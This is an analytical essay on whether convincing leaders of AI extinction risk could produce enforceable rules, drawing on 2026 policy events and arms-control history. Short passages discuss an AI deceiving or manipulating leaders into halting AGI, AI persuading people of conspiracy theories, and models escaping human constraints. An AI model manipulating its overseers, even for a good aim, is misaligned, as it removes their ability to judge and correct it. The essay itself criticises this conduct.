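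Otto Barten finds that the public doubts AI could ever be powerful enough to take over. A controlled test demonstrating that much power would be hard to dismiss, but it would not show that the AI would misuse its power, and it may make a leader want the technology more. In Barten's "gentle foom", an aligned AI displays its abilities and then switches itself off. This would prove that someone had built a very powerful AI that behaved well, and a leader could reasonably conclude that their own engineers might do the same. Showing an AI that misbehaves despite its developers' best efforts would be a more convincing warning, provided the leader's own staff could repeat the test. Otherwise a rival could dismiss it as staged.

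Manipulation is objectionable even when its goal is good. If an AI tricks a leader into halting AGI, whoever designed the trick has made the decision, and the leader has not weighed the danger. The leader is then in no position to notice if the AI has misjudged the risk. An AI that manipulated its overseers would also fail the basic test of alignment, since they could no longer tell whether it was doing what they intended.

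Beliefs produced this way can collapse when people learn they were deceived. After the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, the participants whom the AI had talked into a conspiracy theory learned that it had misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In a later experiment, one participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction.

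This correction combined the news of the deception with new evidence against theories that were mostly false, so the experiment doesn't show how much effect the news alone would have. A true belief might survive better, because honest reasons for it would remain. Still, a leader who discovered that an AI had faked its evidence of danger would have good reason to distrust its genuine evidence too. Rival governments, and companies that lost money from a halt, would have strong reasons to look for the deception and could use their own AIs to help find it.

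### If only a few people need convincing

Defenders of persuasion can reply that averages over thousands of strangers are irrelevant, because a handful of heads of government and laboratory leaders may decide whether anyone builds superintelligence in the next few years. These leaders could spend days on the question, have their advisers attack the argument, and ask for whatever tests would settle it, so evidence could convince them even if rhetoric would not.

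The experiments support this reply. A leader who has agreed to a briefing is like Kalla's participants who had the open conversation, not those whose chatbot tried to persuade them covertly. The AI in *Just the Facts* succeeded by supplying good counterevidence and didn't need to hide its purpose. Evidence can also produce unusually large changes in belief. In the first experiment on promoting conspiracy theories, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

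Advisers may make a leader harder to persuade, though, and a small group is not necessarily easier to persuade when every member must agree. Suppose eight people must all agree, and the AI has a 48% chance of persuading each of them, the rate it achieved with ordinary opponents of a policy. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all eight agree is about 0.3%. Even at 90% each, it is only 43%. Agreement might be more likely if the leaders talk to one another and see others changing their minds, but one confident sceptic could also dissuade the rest.

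A larger difficulty is that an AI can only present evidence that exists. Fact-checks rated 91% of the conspiracy theories in the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues as false, so the AI could usually draw on well-established facts. There are no comparable facts about how a superintelligence would behave, and the people who know the existing arguments best seem to be the hardest to persuade. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard in which Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that superintelligence threatens human extinction. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate of the risk. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. The sample was small and its members had chosen to attend, but *Why do Experts Disagree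 on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a similar result from a survey in which AI experts read texts on AI safety. They became only slightly more concerned, and the change was too small to rule out chance.

These experts were responding to arguments written by people. A much more capable AI might find evidence that nobody has yet, such as a repeatable experiment in which every known training method produces a system that turns on its developers once it is strong enough. This possibility is the strongest reason to hope that an AI could persuade the world's leaders. Today's experiments can't rule it out, because they measure how well AI presents what is already known. The effect of such evidence could also last, since a convinced leader could pass it on to advisers and successors, who could repeat the experiment themselves.

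## How conviction becomes a binding rule

A president who becomes convinced that superintelligence could kill everyone still has to stop people from building it. Legislators have to pass a law, rival states have to agree on a text and ratify it, and somebody has to hire inspectors. Most of these people will not have heard what convinced the president. The usual route to a binding rule has six steps, though governments can take some of them in a different order.

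| Step | Who can block it | Why conviction may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Voters with other priorities | People who worry about AI may vote on prices or immigration |
| Leaders' stated support | Heads of government and their advisers | A leader can praise safety without giving anything up |
| Domestic law | In the United States, either chamber of Congress, 41 senators or the president | People who want a law disagree about what it should contain |
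| Agreed international text | Any state able to build dangerous AI | Rivals agree most easily on wording too vague to limit anyone |
| Ratification | In the United States, 34 senators | The leader who signed may lose office, or interest may fade |
| Operating inspectorate | Any state that withholds money, staff or access | The rule may take effect before anyone can check it |

In the US Senate, 41 members can block most bills by refusing to end debate, and 34 can defeat a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote. Concern about AI rose at almost every level in 2026, which makes the year a useful test of whether concern leads to binding rules. By early December, it had led to no new American law or international agreement that limits how capable an AI anyone may build.

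### Voters and companies

In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). A majority that large gives politicians a reason to act, but it doesn't show what people would give up to slow AI down. Someone can hold this view because they worry about jobs or deepfakes and have no opinion about superintelligence.

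On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate pause. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for oversight, and the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 29 September, the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

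Conviction changed what some companies did. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman also slowed his company's development. Nobody compelled either company, so this is some evidence that persuasion can suffice. But six weeks is a short delay, and Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. By November, he was arguing that only a legal mandate could make every company comply.

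Even people who sound very alarmed may not be alarmed enough to make a pause stable. ABC News reports that a leading safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at 10%. That is below the 34% at which cheating stops being worthwhile in Li Gan's example.

### Getting a law through Congress

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and independent audits, place evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block training or releases. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. In June, Anthropic had proposed civil penalties that would be tied to a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

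On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and prove that their safeguards work before crossing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Both companies want a limit but don't yet agree on how to measure it, and a regulator can't enforce a limit that nobody knows how to measure. Neither proposal had become a rule by the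 time Kaplan replied.

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were seeking rules that would shut out smaller ones. He argued that a big laboratory with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs, while businesses running many small custom models cannot. This is a fair objection to a law that covers every model, but Congress could answer it by regulating only the most expensive training runs. However, VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and modify.

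Sacks did not accept that the danger justified such a law. In September, he said that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). According to Constantin (*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026), he prefers product liability to government approval. Europe's strict liability rules, due to start on 9 December, take that approach. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harms they would have to pay for afterwards, but nobody would be alive to sue them after human extinction.

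Members of Congress who wanted a law also disagreed about which one, so even people who agree completely about the danger can vote against each other's bills. After the September calls, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, favoured a "partnership" with AI companies. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI supported bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan spent months negotiating the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that Obernolte had struggled to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Anthropic wanted to keep the state rules unless Congress passed something at least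 as strict.

Trahan wrote that one reason for supporting the bill was the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking abilities. This is a small piece of evidence that demonstrations can succeed where arguments have not. In late November, Axios reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees thought their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Leading Democrats responded by demanding new restrictions, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026).

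### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington on 25 September by agreeing to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of superintelligence and a channel for reporting serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The channel was for the time being an open line between US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, with no standing body of technical experts, according to *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026). Neither measure requires either country to limit its AI development.

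The warnings from China then grew stronger. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But an essay in a party journal has no legal force and may not be sincere.

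Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Bessent said the new dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The dispute over American restrictions on chip exports remained unresolved.

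Almost every leader could support "human control". Xi had used similar words in September, and on 30 November Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact built on the same principle. Both people who want to ban superintelligence and people who want to build it first and expect to control it can sign such a pact. Trump, who had said that "whoever wins with AI wins", could sign it without giving anything up.

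### A court without the great powers

In *The Discursive Process of Legalization*, Nicole Deitelhoff (2009) argues that persuasion produced a stronger International Criminal Court than the great powers wanted. The court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. A group of smaller states, supported by campaigners, shifted the negotiations from bargaining over national interests to arguing about what a fair court would require. In Deitelhoff's account, this changed the minds of enough governments to create the stronger court.

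In 1998, 120 states voted for the International Criminal Court's founding treaty and seven voted against, including the United States and China. Britain and France joined. The United States and Russia signed in 2000 but never ratified, and both later announced that they did not intend to. China and India never signed. The American case shows how easily a treaty can fail between signing and ratification. Bill Clinton signed in the last weeks of his presidency, and George W. Bush's administration renounced the signature less than two years later.

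An international court can be useful without the great powers because it can still try crimes committed in member countries. A treaty against superintelligence that left out the United States and China would exempt the companies closest to building it. Persuasion would therefore have to work on the kind of state that it failed to bring into the court. A coalition of other countries might still have some leverage if it included those that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines.

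It is also hard to know how much persuasion contributed to the court's creation. *The false promise of the better argument* (Hanrieder, 2011) points out that nobody can observe whether a person has been genuinely persuaded. For example, a government may have voted for the court because it was convinced, because it wanted to please its allies, or because it never expected to be a defendant. Researchers who credit an agreement to the better argument therefore have to decide for themselves which argument was better, so their explanation depends on their own moral views. This criticism makes the court weaker evidence that moral argument can overcome the interests of states, though it doesn't show that persuasion failed.

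### How Britain persuaded the United States

The founding of NATO is a better-documented case, in which a great power did change its mind. *Persuasion in International Politics* (Walsh, 2005) defines persuasion as changing a government's beliefs about which policy will get it what it already wants. This requires the government to think that the persuader knows more than it does and has reason to be honest.

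Until late 1947, American officials rejected calls for an alliance with Western Europe because they still hoped to settle with the Soviet Union. They became less sure of this policy when talks over Germany collapsed that December. Britain's foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, then proposed "a sort of spiritual federation of the west". The US secretary of state, George Marshall, found this too vague to act on, but took Bevin more seriously in January, when he proposed a straightforward military alliance instead. British warnings about Soviet behaviour had also proved accurate, which made Bevin seem well informed.

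Marshall's department still suspected that the Europeans wanted America to pay for their defence. On 17 March 1948, Britain signed the Brussels Pact, which committed it to defend France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. It also changed its war plans so that its troops in Germany would fight a Soviet attack instead of withdrawing. Walsh calls such steps costly signals, because a state that was only pretending to share America's aims would not have taken them. By 1 April, American officials had agreed in secret talks to negotiate a formal alliance.

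Walsh supports this account with declassified papers. This partly answers Hanrieder's objection, because officials had less reason to pose in private. But it is a single case, and other events may have mattered, such as the Communist seizure of power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, just before the Americans changed their position. Britain was also asking for help against a common enemy, whereas an agreement on superintelligence would require two rivals to restrain themselves for each other's benefit.

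AI companies know more about their models than any government does, but they often lack the trust a persuader also needs. A law might help them against competitors, so the charge of regulatory capture can damage their case even if everything they say about the danger is true. In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and ask for nothing in return. On Walsh's account, doing so would be a costly signal, and a company that stopped training for a year would be more credible than one that delayed for six weeks.

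Walsh notes that parties with different aims can also persuade each other if a neutral expert can verify their claims or if liars face a penalty. Walsh doubts that either condition is likely between states, which have no authority above them. But if inspection could show whether a Chinese or American warning was true, it would help the two countries reach an agreement as well as police it.

### Domestic rules first, or an agreement in stages

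The Brussels Pact suggests one reason for the United States to restrain its own companies before it has a deal with China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers another. Slowing the American frontier would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms. Their earlier plan, *AI 2040*, put an international agreement first, but they came to think that starting in the United States might be more realistic. They would move to international rules as early as possible.

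Their proposals begin with the simplest to enforce:

- A temporary pause on improving the most advanced models. The government could, for example, require companies to use all their compute to run existing models for customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes. Outside auditors would check the shares.
- A delay before companies can use a new model for AI research, perhaps nine months after its training ends. This would be an alternative to the minimum shares.
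- A maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would judge.

Lifland and colleagues think a rule that limits existential risk would be the best option if governments could run it well, but they warn that it depends on subjective judgements. The threshold also matters a great deal. In their example, a company that stayed at a limit of 1% existential risk a month would create a risk of about 11% over a year.

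A domestic rule is useful as a signal only to a rival who is already worried. In Gan's example, American restraint could persuade China to pause too if China put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, but not at 20%.

Some argue for staged agreements because the two governments can agree on so little now. They could begin with incident reports and shared testing methods, then announce large training runs in advance, and only later accept limits. Each stage would require less conviction than the next and would give officials practice in checking what the other side told them. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both countries value AI for competition, but other analysts thought modest steps could lead to deeper cooperation.

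The early stages may not lead to the later ones, though, because they don't show whether either government would give anything up. Trump could accept an incident channel in September and reject global rules in November without contradicting himself. Negotiators could reduce this problem by writing the later stages into the first agreement, with a definite trigger for each. OpenAI's proposal is structured this way, since companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit, but it needs a measure of capability that everyone accepts.

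### Whether the institutions can wait

Some supporters of persuasion expect institutions to follow easily once people are convinced. Lifland and colleagues lend this view some support, since they think the US government could require its companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. NATO's history also partly supports it. American officials agreed to negotiate an alliance only about two weeks after the Brussels Pact. But they then had to win over Congress, and they kept the treaty out of the 1948 election campaign. The Senate approved it in July 1949, 19 months after Bevin's first proposal.

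The International Criminal Court took longer to become effective. Its treaty came into force in 2002, four years after the vote to adopt it, and the court did not convict anyone until 2012. A body inspecting AI development would need technical staff, access to secret facilities and methods that rivals trusted. If it took even half as long as the court, the agreement would depend on unchecked promises for years.

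Conviction may fade before a treaty can be enforced. Suppose a serious accident convinces enough politicians to act, but their support lasts only a year. If drafting a treaty takes six months, ratifying it takes another six, and building an inspectorate takes a year after that, the treaty would come into force just as support ran out, and nobody could yet check compliance. If officials had already drafted the text and trained the inspectors, the whole system could be working after six months. Researchers at MIRI have written a draft treaty, though governments would still have to negotiate over it.

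Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that by October Washington was losing patience with the leaders of AI companies, who were becoming a political liability. But the companies made stronger proposals in November and more politicians joined them, so their campaign still had influence. The year's events don't establish whether strong conviction makes institutions easy to build, because Trump, who could block both a law and a treaty, still wanted to win the race.

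The evidence supports preparing early. A simple domestic pause could come soon after a president changed their mind, but a pause that a distrustful rival could verify would take much longer to build. A government could start developing the tools the 1,100 employees asked for, and training people to use them, without first deciding to stop, as with MIRI's off-switch.

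## What past agreements show about promises without inspection

A pause that began before anyone could check it would rest on promises, possibly for years. States have relied on unchecked promises before, and have also made agreements backed by inspections or trade penalties. Five such treaties had very different results.

| Agreement | What members promised | What others could check | What a violator faced | What happened |
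|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | States without nuclear weapons will not acquire them | At first, mainly the nuclear material that members declared | Referral to the UN Security Council | Iraq hid a programme until 1991, and North Korea left and built a bomb |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Never to make or keep biological weapons | Nothing, apart from what spies could find | A complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto | The Soviet Union expanded its programme |
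| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | To phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Production and trade figures, and the air itself | Loss of trade in those chemicals | Members phased out nearly all of them |
| START, 1991 | The United States and the Soviet Union will cut their long-range nuclear forces | Missiles and bombers, through satellites, shared data and inspections | The other side could stop cutting too | Both sides met the limits by 2001 |
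| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | To destroy all chemical weapons | Declared weapons and factories, and in principle any other site | Loss of treaty rights and referral to the UN | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, but Syria kept and used some weapons |

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union had helped to write it but was already preparing to break it. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes how Soviet leaders founded Biopreparat in 1973 and 1974 to hide weapons research inside a civilian biotechnology industry. At its height, it had 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 staff, and military laboratories employed perhaps 15,000 more. Before 1985, the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles that could carry plague.

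According to Davis, Soviet leaders did not believe that the United States would be foolish enough to give up its own biological weapons, so they thought the treaty was worthless. The United States had given them up, but had no way to prove this to a suspicious rival. Inspections could have helped the United States show that it was complying, as well as exposing Soviet violations.

Western governments also missed the warning signs. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and a senior British official was still calling the biological threat "nebulous". The West learned the truth mainly from defectors. The director of a Biopreparat institute fled in 1989, 14 years after the treaty came into force, and British and American experts first visited the facilities in January 1991. President Boris Yeltsin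 of Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had run since the treaty began, according to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*.

Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets and defensive research. Daley (2026) reports in *Proving the Negative* that members also disagreed about export controls. Grunden and Tuovinen (2025) report in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* that no treaty on biological warfare yet requires members to accept verification.

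### What inspectors found and missed

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and destroyed them while inspectors watched. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. Russia finished in 2017, but in March 2018 someone used Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed, to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Inspectors had confirmed that Russia destroyed the weapons it declared, but not that it had declared all of them.

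Syria is the hardest case for the convention. In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Under threat of American air strikes, the Syrian government joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships removed for destruction. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government, and Russia then vetoed an extension of their mandate. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After the government fell in December 2024, inspectors learned of more than 100 further sites that might have belonged to its chemical weapons programme.

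Inspection backed by a threat of force removed most of Syria's chemical arsenal, which probably saved many lives. A similar result would not be a success for an agreement on superintelligence, because a single hidden project might cause a catastrophe.

Nuclear inspectors had made a similar mistake in Iraq. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked the material that states had declared. Iraq accepted these checks while secretly building equipment to enrich uranium, some of it at a site that inspectors regularly visited. Inspectors uncovered the full programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to give them much wider access. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and test for traces of nuclear material.

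In 1992, inspectors using better methods took samples which suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused a fuller inspection, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had warned other governments more than a decade before the test, but those governments did not prevent it.

The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* that no country has built nuclear weapons while under the Nonproliferation Treaty's safeguards. This is a good record, but most members may never have wanted a bomb. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that statistical studies trying to separate the treaty's effect from members' motives have reached different answers.

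START worked well while both sides wanted it. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases, and by December 2001 both countries had met the treaty's limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011. According to *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

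The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States often avoids confronting violators to protect the negotiating process, and that it may keep observing an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. If this is right, better inspection would achieve less than its supporters hope, because violators could expect to go unpunished even when caught.

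### The threat of losing trade

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members agreed to stop trading these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Richer members also paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Every country eventually joined, and they phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*.

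Members could also detect cheating without entering anyone's factories. In 2018, scientists measuring the atmosphere found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. Atmospheric measurements would not reveal a forbidden AI training run, though it uses a lot of electricity.

The penalties were probably easier to accept because few people wanted CFCs for their own sake. Companies were developing substitutes, and refrigerators that used them worked about as well. A government that gave up superintelligence would have no comparable substitute for the military and economic power it hoped to gain.

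### Restraint without inspectors

Restraint has sometimes lasted without inspectors. In November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons before any treaty required it. Davis reports that the American programme had approved seven agents for use and could produce 650 tons a month at one plant. Nixon's government destroyed the stocks without asking the Soviet Union to do the same.

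No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although nuclear powers have fought opponents that could not retaliate in kind. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using one, even though no inspector was preventing it from doing so.

Scientists have also mostly observed a norm against heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA of future children and their descendants. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to proceed until safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm survived, but it had not stopped him, and several scientists who knew of his plans had not raised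 the alarm in time.

Low military value might explain some of this restraint. Grunden and Tuovinen argue that deterrence, technical limits and the weapons' drawbacks may account for the absence of mass biological and chemical warfare. Germs can die in storage or spread back to the attacker, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. But Soviet leaders knew about the same drawbacks and still spent heavily on biological weapons. Davis also argues that Nixon's decision misled people into thinking the American programme had failed, when it had produced usable weapons.

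Visibility explains more about whether weapons are used than whether they are developed. Everyone would know if a nuclear bomb exploded, and usually who dropped it, so an attacker would have to expect retaliation or lasting hostility. Biopreparat's research on biological weapons was much easier to hide. The public learned of He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment only after the twins were born, and he revealed it himself.

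Moral revulsion probably helped in all three cases, and it best explains why so many scientists condemned He. But it did not keep tens of thousands of people from working for Biopreparat. The Soviet Union never used its biological arsenal in war, which *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* attributes to the weapons' destructive power. Revulsion was much better at preventing use than preparation. This is a poor sign for relying on it to halt unsafe AGI if, as Hunter Ash argued, building unsafe AGI and using it are the same act.

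### Why states refuse inspectors

Despite the record of unchecked promises, rivals often refuse inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to what they call the transparency–security trade-off. The openness that would show whether a state is cheating can also show its enemies how to attack it.

In their model, a state can arm in secret while a rival watches for signs of it. The state compares what it might gain from a new weapon with what it would lose if the agreement collapsed. Suppose a year of cheating costs 1 and has a 10% chance of producing a weapon that leaves the state 60 better off than if it were punished. The expected gain is 10% of 60, minus the cost of 1, or 5. The agreement is worth 10 to the state, and the state loses that value if the weapon works or if monitors catch the attempt. The state therefore does not gain from cheating if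 monitors have at least a 44% chance of catching an attempt that has not yet succeeded.

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much speed matters. If the chance of success within a year rises to 15%, deterring the state requires a 76% chance of catching it. At 20%, even certain detection does not deter it, because it may finish before anyone can respond. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state can make only modest progress before its rival can react. That was reasonable for battleships, which took years to build, but may not be for AI.

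Coe and Vaynman conclude that rivals could always find a level of monitoring that made an agreement worthwhile if openness carried no military risk. In practice, there may be no level that both sides accept. For example, if one state needs a 60% chance of catching cheating, but the access required for even a 50% chance would help it win a war against the other, the two cannot agree, even if both sincerely want to disarm.

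Iraq is the clearest example of a government resisting inspection to protect secrets other than weapons. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also slept in them. The office that had concealed the weapons also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A government that refuses to open its AI laboratories may likewise be protecting other secrets, but it may also be cheating.

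Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to agree on limits for armies or aircraft. Spies and newspapers could easily find a battleship under construction, but a factory making civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Only inspectors could have told whether it had switched, and Britain did not want inspectors to discover how few military supplies it had.

Some countries still cheated on the naval limits. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom report in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons, 3,000 more than the treaty allowed, and that an Italian cruiser exceeded its announced weight by 20%. Outsiders could count the ships but not weigh them. Coe and Vaynman consider the agreement a success because large violations would have been obvious, and it restrained spending on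 big warships for more than a decade. A similar agreement on AI would be adequate only if small violations were also harmless.

States can sometimes redesign inspections to reveal less. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and any place, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed much narrower access. At a Soviet missile factory, for example, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the treaty.

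Political change contributed to this success alongside technical ingenuity. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, and his government decided that the armed forces had exaggerated the risk from inspections. Vaynman argues that leadership changes and other political upheavals can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). Persuasion could also help, by convincing leaders that some of the secrets they protect matter less than an agreement.

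The three historical settings that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. This makes their explanation important, but the trade-off may not have caused all of that arming. Some governments wanted to conquer their neighbours and might have refused any arms limit that would have stopped them.

### Agreements that ask for little

Many scholars of international law have been more optimistic about promises. They observe that states usually keep their treaties even when nobody threatens to punish them. They attribute most violations to unclear wording, lack of money or events outside a government's control, and they recommend help rather than punishment. Russia's slow destruction of its chemical weapons fits this account, since Russia was short of money and other countries helped to pay.

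Downs and colleagues argue that this good record is misleading because states choose which treaties to sign, so the treaties researchers can observe are not a fair sample of those that states might have signed. They compare the optimists to a school board member who doubts that cutting the music budget did any harm. She counts about as many mistakes at concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, as in a rival district that made no cuts. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. In the same way, states may keep their promises because they promised little more than they already intended to do.

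Downs and colleagues measure the "depth" of a treaty by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. Deeper treaties bring larger benefits but also tempt states more to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement. In their example, two countries begin with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if each country can punish cheating for two periods. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

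Arms control has often been shallow by this measure. SALT II, which the superpowers signed in 1979, limited missile launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. START cut warheads by about 40%, but the Soviet Union collapsed months after signing it, and Russia might have cut its forces anyway. Downs and colleagues also doubt the Montreal Protocol's early effect, because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before countries ratified it. Members later tightened the rules considerably, so this criticism applies better to the original agreement than to the eventual phase-out.

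Trade agreements gained stronger enforcement as their commitments grew. Under the earlier world trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could veto the penalty, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments made much larger cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization and made retaliation almost automatic. Downs and colleagues think members would not have accepted the cuts without this stronger enforcement.

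Researchers still disagree about how much signing a treaty changes a government's behaviour. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Von Stein (2005) studied International Monetary Fund members that had committed not to restrict payments, and attributed much of their compliance to the conditions that had led them to sign. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found that the commitment did constrain governments. A later review of 224 studies found that treaties outside trade and finance had mostly failed to achieve their aims, and that enforcement was the only design feature likely to improve them.

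The selection problem makes it easy to misjudge an early AI agreement. Suppose two countries promise not to train a model with more than ten times the compute they had planned to use that year. Both would comply without giving anything up, and inspectors could confirm that they had complied. Their compliance would provide almost no evidence about whether they would accept a halt.

### How AI compares

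AI development shares important features with each of these cases, but none is a close match.

| Precedent | What AI shares with it | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships and missile silos | The largest projects need big, visible sites | A data centre looks much the same whatever its chips are doing |
| Biological weapons | The same equipment has civilian and military uses | Leading AI projects still need huge numbers of scarce chips |
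| Chemical weapons | Private industry has much of the relevant equipment | People can copy a trained model almost instantly, so destroying one copy may achieve little |
| Nuclear weapons | A few suppliers control an essential input | Companies, not governments, build most advanced AI |
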